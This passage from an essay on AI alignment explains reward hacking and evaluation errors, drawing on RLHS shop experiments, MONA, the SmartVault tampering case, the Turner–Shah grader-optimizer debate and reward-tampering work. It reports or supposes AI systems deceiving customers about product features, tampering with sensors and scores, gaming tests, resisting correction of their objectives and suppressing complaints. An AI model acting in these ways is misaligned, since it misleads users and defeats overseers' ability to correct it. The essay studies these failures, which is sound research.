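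The main experiment used a simulated online shop. The customer needed a particular feature but had to ask a chatbot, which could see the features of three products. A large language model played the customer, chose whether to buy, and compared the service of two chatbots. In the ordinary version, it compared them straight after the conversations. In the hindsight version, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it bought had the required resolution. The researchers then trained chatbots on each set of preferences.

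The customer's real benefit counted as 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product without the required feature. If they bought a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid. The table gives results for one chatbot, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| What the judge saw during training | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
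|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Conversation and simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with a much smaller world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on first impressions left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing, which would have scored 0. It got its high ratings partly by claiming that products had features they lacked. Hindsight training still mostly worked when the chatbot's own, less accurate model simulated the outcomes.

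Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. They rated the service, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Those who had bought something could also return it, and the regret rate was based on these returns.

| Measure | Trained on first impressions | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
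| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The later ratings and the real benefit each differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have missed both differences.

The study covers a narrow type of advice with a requirement that is easy to check. The participants weren't spending their own money, and they tested the chatbots without helping to train them. To check whether the simulated customer was a reasonable substitute, the researchers had 30 people compare the chatbots in each of ten scenarios. The majority agreed with the simulated customer in all ten, though that is a small number of scenarios.

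Later work gives partial support. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested the RLHF-trained models from this study on further tasks and also concluded that the training made them more indifferent to truth. Because it reused the same models, it isn't an independent replication of the training result. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at ratings from real chatbot users. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was lower when the user's judgment or actions showed signs of distortion, and users often expressed regret in these conversations. This fits the shop result, where satisfaction fell once people learned the outcome, but it doesn't test hindsight training.

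### Why both results can hold

The two methods address different failures. A false claim about a television wins undeserved approval in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent this. They accept that Liang and colleagues' proposal addresses such failures, but warn that feedback on outcomes can reinforce multi-step strategies that no judge understands. They would rather keep judging by foresight and improve the judges, for instance with help from AI systems.

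The loan task with the frozen decision-maker resembles the online shop in that one model writes a text, a second model acts on it, and the result affects the reward. Yet outcome feedback brought back discrimination in the loan task and made the shop's chatbot more honest, probably because the two tasks judged outcomes by different standards. In the shop, the judge learned whether the customer got the required feature, which is close to what the customer wants. In the loan task, the reward favored decisions that matched nationality, which the designers didn't want. Better information about outcomes corrects a judge's forecast, but when outcomes are scored wrongly, it also gives the wrong score more influence over earlier steps.

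The hospital's managers would also have to choose between judging a plan and judging its predicted outcome. Managers who read a persuasive proposal for double shifts may expect a 25-minute wait, and an accurate simulation showing 55 minutes would correct them. But if the plan is to stop recording arrivals, they would see the trick by reading the proposal, while a predicted recorded wait of 0 would look excellent. Showing them both the plan and its predicted outcome would let them catch both of these mistakes, provided that they understand the plan.

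MONA leaves errors in the judge's approval of each step, whether they come from a bad forecast or a bad standard. The agent still has an incentive to make its next action look better than it is. In the programming task, for example, it could, in a single step, write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. Designers therefore have to keep steps small enough to judge. The judge may also still underrate good plans that are hard to understand, and reject them.

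RLHS leaves errors in the simulated outcome and in the judge's rating of it. Liang and colleagues point out that what the chatbot says can't make the world model's forecast more favorable if the world model never receives the conversation. Training can still exploit an existing error that makes outcomes look better than they would be. If the world model wrongly predicted that every expensive television had 8K resolution, the chatbot would get good ratings for recommending expensive televisions.

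The judge may also see too little of the outcome. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, found that it had the racks and had no reason to complain, because the simulated outcome didn't show that the other model was $180 cheaper.

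A simulation that stops early misses later harm as well. Liang and colleagues prove that if the judge sees N steps of the outcome, leaving out the rest can change the difference in value between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 when no steps are shown, about 1.1 for 20 steps and about 0.05 for 50. The calculation assumes that the steps shown are accurate.

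### A correct prediction can still fool the judge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a case in which a judge can be fooled even when the predictions are accurate. An imaginary building called the SmartVault uses AI to guard a diamond. Its world model takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search chooses the actions with the best-rated video. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they have to judge by the video alone.

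Now suppose that one sequence allows a thief to take the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it. The world model correctly predicts a video of a safe diamond, and the judge approves. In the terms used so far, this is a value error. If V is 1 when the judge thinks the diamond is safe and 0 otherwise, then

V(M(s, p)) − V(o) = 1 − 1 = 0

V(o) − V*(o) = 1 − 0 = 1

The first line is zero because the camera shows just what the world model predicted. The same thing happened when the hospital stopped recording arrivals.

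The judge wants the diamond to be safe and would reject the plan on learning of the theft. The failure is still a value error because the judge mistakenly infers the state of the room from the picture while scoring, which is V's role. If the world model had to predict the diamond's location and its output were "in the vault", the same failure would be a prediction error. The SmartVault's world model doesn't predict the diamond's location, and more accurate video predictions would only help the search find tampering that works.

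### Proposed replies to sensor tampering

Adding more cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on this, because the search would still favor any plan that fools every camera. Developers could also reject plans that people can't understand. MONA does roughly this, and the MONA agent left the camera alone in Camera Dropbox, a small version of the problem. But Christiano and colleagues worry that systems with incomprehensible plans may be so effective that someone will build them anyway.

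To predict the false picture correctly, the world model probably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations. They therefore propose training a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads those calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

People can provide training answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would match all of those answers if they were correct. A "direct translator" puts what the world model represents into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. When a thief fools the camera, the translator outputs that the diamond is gone and the simulator outputs that it is safe, so the simulator gives the judge no protection. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the simulator fits them better than the translator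 does.

Christiano and colleagues try several ways to make training produce the translator, and look for a plausible case in which each would fail.

| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Have people tamper with the vault and label what they did | A reporter can simulate a more careful observer, who still misses tricks beyond human knowledge |
| Use AI to improve people's understanding before they answer | The world model may learn things faster than people can, even with help |
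| Favor the simplest reporter | Translating a very large world model may be more complicated than simulating a person |
| Favor the reporter that needs the least computation | Translation may also be slow, and human reasoning may be cheap to imitate |
| Favor reporters that use early stages of the world model's calculation | If a thief disables the camera first, what people will believe is settled before the theft is |
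| Penalize inconsistent answers across similar situations | A dishonest reporter can keep its answers consistent |

These cases show only that each proposal could fail. The paper deliberately looks for worst cases because a method that works on today's systems might stop working once AI systems know much more than people do. It considers the penalty on computation more hopeful than the earlier ideas because the translator can reuse computation that the world model has already done.

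The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later proposes checking why the diamond appears in the predicted picture. Researchers would first find an explanation that holds in cases without tampering, where the camera shows a diamond because there is one in front of it. For a new plan, they would test whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted picture. If it doesn't, they could reject the plan without knowing what went wrong.

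Researchers have also begun testing whether they can extract hidden knowledge from language models. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Extraction worked best when the researchers wrote the beginning of a model's reply and let the model complete it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cautions that researchers have tested such techniques on models that were not built to resist them.

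Natural language autoencoders, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on the inner workings of neural networks, read the model's internal activity more directly. One copy of a language model describes that activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training and revealed traits of the user, such as gender. But training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, whether or not they are true. The secrets in these experiments are also easy for people to understand and check, while the SmartVault's most dangerous plans might rely on facts that people have no concepts for.

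## Does the planner itself have a reason to avoid these errors?

A search can exploit an upward error even if no part of the planner intends it. But some planners can reason about their own forecasts and scores, so their aims may give them a reason to avoid such errors or to look for them. In 2022, several AI alignment researchers argued about this on a web forum, mostly using the example of an AI that is supposed to make diamonds.

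### Turner's case against aiming at evaluations

Alex Turner began the debate by criticizing a common kind of proposal, in which an actor suggests plans and a grader rates them. The grader estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and the designers train the actor to find the plan with the highest estimate. Turner calls such an actor a grader-optimizer. It aims for a high rating and values diamonds only as a way to raise it. If a plan would produce no diamonds but the grader mistakenly rates it above every accurately rated plan, the actor has a reason to prefer it.

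The actor can exploit the grader's errors without tampering with anything. The grader could be a mathematical function, or a rule such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan if he thought about it for a while. The actor can't bribe Einstein, but some plans would confuse or manipulate him, and the actor is looking for whichever plan he would rate highest.

Turner compares two ways a mother might change a son who has been goofing off at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing things she would rate as hard work. In Turner's story, the boy who cares about working hard walks away from friends discussing a video game because he predicts the conversation will make him daydream in class. The boy who cares about his mother's ratings has a reason to look for weak points in her judgment.

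Using ratings to choose doesn't make someone a grader-optimizer. A man might think of five ways to spend the day with his brother and pick the one that sounds like the most fun. He wants a fun day, not a plan designed to sound fun. Turner also excludes grades that developers use only as rewards in training, since these shape what a system aims at without necessarily becoming its aim.

The criticism applies to the approval-directed agents that Christiano proposed, at least if they choose among many possible actions. Turner thinks the problem is mild for an agent with a handful of possible actions, but serious for one whose actions include writing three paragraphs of English. The number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10 billion ten-step plans, and the grader must not give any bad one the top rating. Turner was about 95 percent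 confident that developers will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

### Two aims that one score can serve

Charles Foster, who largely agreed with Turner, at first argued that a grader-optimizer works against its own interests. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that an agent can regard its grader as mistaken only if some other part of the agent judges the grader. Without such a part, the agent maximizes the grader's output with no internal conflict. Shah's example was AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions to maximize its expected reward. AIXI would not do better by its own standard if it stopped pursuing reward.

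Foster conceded the point and said he had been imagining a grader that predicts a plan's consequences and then scores them. From the agent's point of view, such a grader can be wrong only about the consequences, because the scoring rule defines what the agent counts as good.

This separates two aims that are easy to confuse. Foster writes U(outcome) for the score the real outcome would get, and EU(plan), where EU stands for expected utility, for the grader's evaluation of the plan. In the notation used so far, these are V(o) and V(M(s, p)). The table applies them to the hospital, including the triple-shift plan, for which the world model predicts an impossible wait of −20 minutes.

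| Plan | EU(plan) | U(outcome) | Managers' real standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire staff | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Double shifts | −25 | −55 | −55 |
| Triple shifts | +20 | −70 | −70 |
| Cease to record arrivals | 0 | 0 | −60 |

A different plan ranks first in each column. A planner that aims for a high EU(plan) chooses triple shifts. If it understands how its world model works, it will look for more plans with impossibly good forecasts. A planner that aims for a high U(outcome) has a reason to distrust a forecast of a negative wait. If it corrects its forecasts, it chooses to stop recording arrivals, because a recorded wait of 0 is what it aims for. Hiring staff ranks first only by the managers' real standard.

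The two aims can also lead to opposite decisions about whether to check a forecast. Suppose the choice is between hiring and double shifts. The world model predicts a 25-minute wait for double shifts, but the planner has seen similar forecasts fail and estimates a 40 percent chance of a 55-minute wait. A trial on one ward would show which figure is right, and the world model would learn from the result.

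| Aim | Expected result without the trial | Expected result with the trial |
|---|---|---|
| High U(outcome) | −37 | −31 |
| High EU(plan) | −25 | −31 |

After the trial, the planner uses double shifts if they work (−25) and hires staff if they don't (−40), which averages −31. That is 6 points better than choosing double shifts without the trial, so a planner whose goal is a short recorded wait has a reason to run it. If the goal is a high evaluation, the planner already has −25, and a closer look can only lower it.

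Shah's objection still applies to the planner with the better aim, because that planner needs some basis for doubting its world model, such as a record of past errors, a second model or the knowledge that waits can't be negative. If the planner has only M to rely on, then V(M(s, p)) is also its best estimate of V(o), and it chooses triple shifts whichever aim it has.

### Choosing how widely to search

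A planner can guard against errors in its forecasts without knowing which forecasts are wrong. Foster pointed out that an agent can predict the results of generating plans by a certain method, as well as the results of carrying out a certain plan. Vivek Hebbar, another participant, suggested that an agent could apply its evaluation to the plan "search very widely and take the highest-rated result". If the agent knows that some plans would fool its evaluation, it should give this search plan a low rating.

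Suppose a flaw in the world model gives the top score to one staffing plan in 1,000, and such a plan would actually lead to a 70-minute wait. Among sound plans, the best of ten would cut the wait to 45 minutes and the best of 1,000 would cut it to 35. A planner that considers ten plans has a 1 percent chance of including a flawed one, and the expected wait is about 45 minutes. If it considers 1,000, the chance rises to 63 percent and the expected wait to about 57 minutes. A planner that aims for short waits and knows these figures will therefore keep its search small, whereas one that aims for a high score will search as many plans as it can.

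Turner thinks reflective agents generally plan in the first way. He observes that people rarely consider more than two or three plans, and that they avoid thoughts they expect to mislead them. Shah doubts that a short list is safe in itself, because its safety also depends on how the plans were chosen. If a consultant writes three proposals to impress the hospital's planner, all three may exploit the planner's errors.

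An agent can also have a reason to avoid errors and still make them. A participant who posts as tailcalled imagined the hard-working boy reading about brain surgery, concluding that it would cure his daydreaming, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen if the boy's world model overrated the plan. Turner claimed only that the boy isn't searching for such mistakes.

Wei Dai gave the more worrying example of people, who mostly care about real outcomes yet often fall into cults and destructive ideologies, sometimes while honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search through as many ideas as a society does, and could come across as many dangerous ones. Turner answered that people had deliberately designed many of these ideas to win converts, so they are a poor guide to what an agent would run into by itself. But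 he also raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are.

### Wrong values can cause the same failures

Shah's main complaint was that Turner had compared an imperfect grader with perfectly instilled values. Developers would have to instill the values through training, which can also go wrong. For example, the AI might put a picture of diamonds in front of its camera. If overseers mistook the picture for real diamonds and rewarded the AI, they would strengthen an aim of producing pictures of diamonds. Or the overseers might reward a plan to make pretty, transparent rocks, which were always diamonds in training. The AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz. In both cases, the designers would fail to get diamonds even though the AI wasn't trying to fool a grader.

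Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. He thinks of a value as a collection of many small influences on decisions, such as a tendency to grab candy when hungry. Someone who lost a few of these influences would still like candy. Shah agreed that a missing influence does little harm, but he worried about an extra, wrong one, such as the pull toward pictures, because the AI would then use its full planning ability to satisfy it.

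Foster argued that an AI with slightly wrong values at least has no reason to widen the gap between its values and its designers' values. Shah replaced the values in Foster's paragraph with a grader and thought the argument was just as true. A grader-optimizer doesn't specifically seek plans that get a high rating but produce no diamonds. It picks the plan with the highest rating, whether or not that plan produces diamonds.

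Shah also objected to Turner's complaint that a grader-optimizer works against itself because its actor tries to trick the grader while the grader tries not to be tricked. He thinks the same conflict exists with direct values if people count as part of the system. They try to make the AI's values match their own, while the AI searches for plans that score well by the values it actually has. He considers this conflict unavoidable whenever one party acts for another. If the match is poor enough, a grader-optimizer manipulates its grader, and an AI with direct values fights people for resources.

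The hospital's planner fits this description. When it aims at a high U(outcome) and stops recording arrivals, it isn't fooling itself, and it is in conflict with the managers rather than with itself.

Foster's strongest argument was that designers of a grader-optimizer must give the AI the aim they intended and also build a grader that it can't exploit, while designers using direct values only have to get the aim right. An AI that directly values the right aim will use its own intelligence to check its plans for mistakes.

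Shah accepted the count but not the conclusion, because he thinks both tasks depend on the same harder one, evaluating the AI's plans accurately. To instill a desire for diamonds, the overseers must be able to tell a real diamond from a picture of one when they give out rewards. If they can do that for every trick the AI might try, they also have a robust grader. Shah called this argument very loose. It could fail if solving perhaps 80 percent of the harder task is enough to instill good values, while a grader needs more than 99 percent.

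The two ended closer together but still disagreed. Foster thought the underlying task was to understand the AI's internal reasons for its decisions. People who understood these reasons could reject a plan that the AI chose because it would fool the grader, even if they couldn't predict the plan's consequences. Shah was happy to count this as a way of evaluating plans accurately, and both agreed it wasn't obvious which design was better.

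Foster still considered direct values more promising, because even with such inspection, a grader-optimizer would be safe only as long as the inspection worked, and it would have no interest of its own in keeping the inspection working. Shah said that if he had to choose, he would take the grader-optimizer, because people don't yet know which values they want to instill, and a grader can give its highest rating to plans that help them find out. He also expected most near-future AI systems to have direct goals, whichever design was better in theory.

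### Evidence from a reinforcement learning run

The participants had little evidence about which aim training produces. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) have since measured how much a language model's behavior depends on what it believes a grader rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

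The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described graders that reward a certain coding style, and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way around. The measure was

grader gap = (how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it) − (how often it uses that style when the grader prefers the opposite)

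A single set of documents would not have been enough, because a model might use a style more often just from reading about it. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, but it stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. The late version's honesty also depended much more on the grader than the early version's did. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

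The researchers checked the measure on a model that others had trained to reward-hack. Its average grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's choices depend on its beliefs about a grader. But a large gap doesn't show that a model is a grader-optimizer, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it wants approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The trend also comes from a single run without safety training, so safety-trained models may differ.

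### Judging the future by the present standard

Earlier work dealt with a related problem, in which an agent can change how it will be scored later. Suppose the hospital's software computes the planner's score every month, and one plan is to edit the software to always report 1,000. A planner that predicts its future scores and tries to make them high will choose this plan.

In 2011 Daniel Dewey described agents that avoid this by applying their current utility function directly to the futures they predict. Such a planner predicts that the recorded wait will still be 60 minutes after the edit, scores that future at −60 and leaves the software alone. Abram Demski later used this idea in discussing how to point an agent at a goal reliably. He explained that the agent uses the scoring rule itself to judge every future, including those in which it has altered the box that computes the score,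 instead of predicting what the box will output. Tom Everitt and co-authors call this approach current-reward-function optimization in their work on reward tampering.

Turner stressed that this doesn't solve the problem he was describing. The boy who wants his mother's approval can apply a fixed model of her present judgment to every future he considers, and still search for plans that the model overrates. Present-utility evaluation also doesn't help when the hospital stops recording arrivals, because the present standard already gives that future a 0. Everitt and co-authors treat this as a separate problem, in which the agent tampers with the information that reaches the reward function but not with the function itself.

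An agent that judges futures this way also has a reason to welcome some repairs and resist others. If the managers offer to improve the world model, the planner should expect better results by its present outcome score. If they offer to rewrite that score so that it counts patients' actual waits, the planner predicts that it will then hire staff and the recorded wait will be 40 minutes, which gets −40 under its present score. If it blocks the rewrite and stops recording arrivals, it gets 0, which is 40 points better, so it has a reason to resist. Everitt and co-authors also consider agents that plan as if their present reward function will guide all their later choices. These agents ignore the effect of a rewrite, so they have no reason to prevent one.

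### Does experience correct predictions but not values?

If the hospital tries double shifts, the planner can see from the recorded wait that its forecast was wrong, but if the hospital stops recording arrivals, nothing the planner observes will show that its score was wrong. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a planner's prediction errors will shrink as it becomes more capable while its value errors remain.

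In probability theory, an observation can shift a planner's belief between two hypotheses only if they give that observation different probabilities. A wait of 55 minutes can therefore help the planner choose between two theories about tired nurses that give it different probabilities, but not between two standards for judging waits, because neither standard is a claim about how long the wait will be.

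One participant gave the example of someone who expects to like coffee, tries it and finds it disgusting. The person wrongly forecast how the coffee would taste to them, and experience corrected that forecast. It didn't correct whatever makes them dislike the taste, so the example doesn't contradict the previous point, even though experience appears to have changed what the person values.

The inference is too optimistic about predictions, since experience directly corrects forecasts only for plans the planner has tried. Suppose the hospital's planner badly overrates 20 staffing plans and can test one every two months. If each failure corrects only the forecast for that plan, the planner moves on to the next most overrated one, and testing them all takes more than three years. If it learns from the first failure that tired nurses work slowly, it may correct most of the other forecasts at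 once. A more capable planner is likely to learn more from each failure, but it can also invent stranger plans, for which its experience is less informative. Agrawal and colleagues retrained world models on the results of executed plans and found that experience with a planner's own choices isn't always enough.

An agent also gets no chance to learn from some mistakes. The boy who lets a friend operate on his brain may not survive to correct his forecast. Shah made a similar point about self-improving agents. He thinks that if people could edit their own brains, several would destroy themselves through lack of caution, without wanting to. In such cases, wanting good real outcomes helps only if the agent is careful before it has any experience of the danger.

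About values, the inference is too pessimistic if the planner is uncertain what its values should be. Dewey's 2011 proposal included agents of this kind. They have several candidate utility functions, and what they observe changes how likely each one is to be right. With two candidates, the score of an outcome is

score(o) = P(V₁ | o) × V₁(o) + P(V₂ | o) × V₂(o)

where o includes everything the agent will have observed by then. The planner averages this score over the outcomes that a plan might have.

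Suppose the hospital's planner thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the managers care about the recorded wait and a 20 percent chance that they care about the actual wait. Stopping the recording of arrivals then has an expected score of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−60) = −12, and hiring staff has −40 under either standard. The planner stops recording arrivals, and the managers complain. If the planner expected a complaint with probability 0.9 from managers who care about actual waits and 0.1 from managers who care only about the record, the chance that they care about actual waits rises to

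(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

The expected score of continuing without records falls to about −42, so the planner hires staff. It also had a reason to ask the managers first. If they had answered honestly, it would have hired staff in the 20 percent of cases where they care about actual waits, raising its expected score from −12 to −8.

The complaint can correct the planner because the planner treats the managers' standard as a fact about the world and its outcome score as a guess about that fact, so part of the value error has become a prediction error. But the correction depends on what the planner assumes complaints mean. If its designers had it assume that managers complain half the time regardless of what they care about, its estimate would stay at 20 percent after any number of complaints. And if it took silence as a sign of approval, even when it had caused the silence,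 it would have a reason to make complaining difficult.
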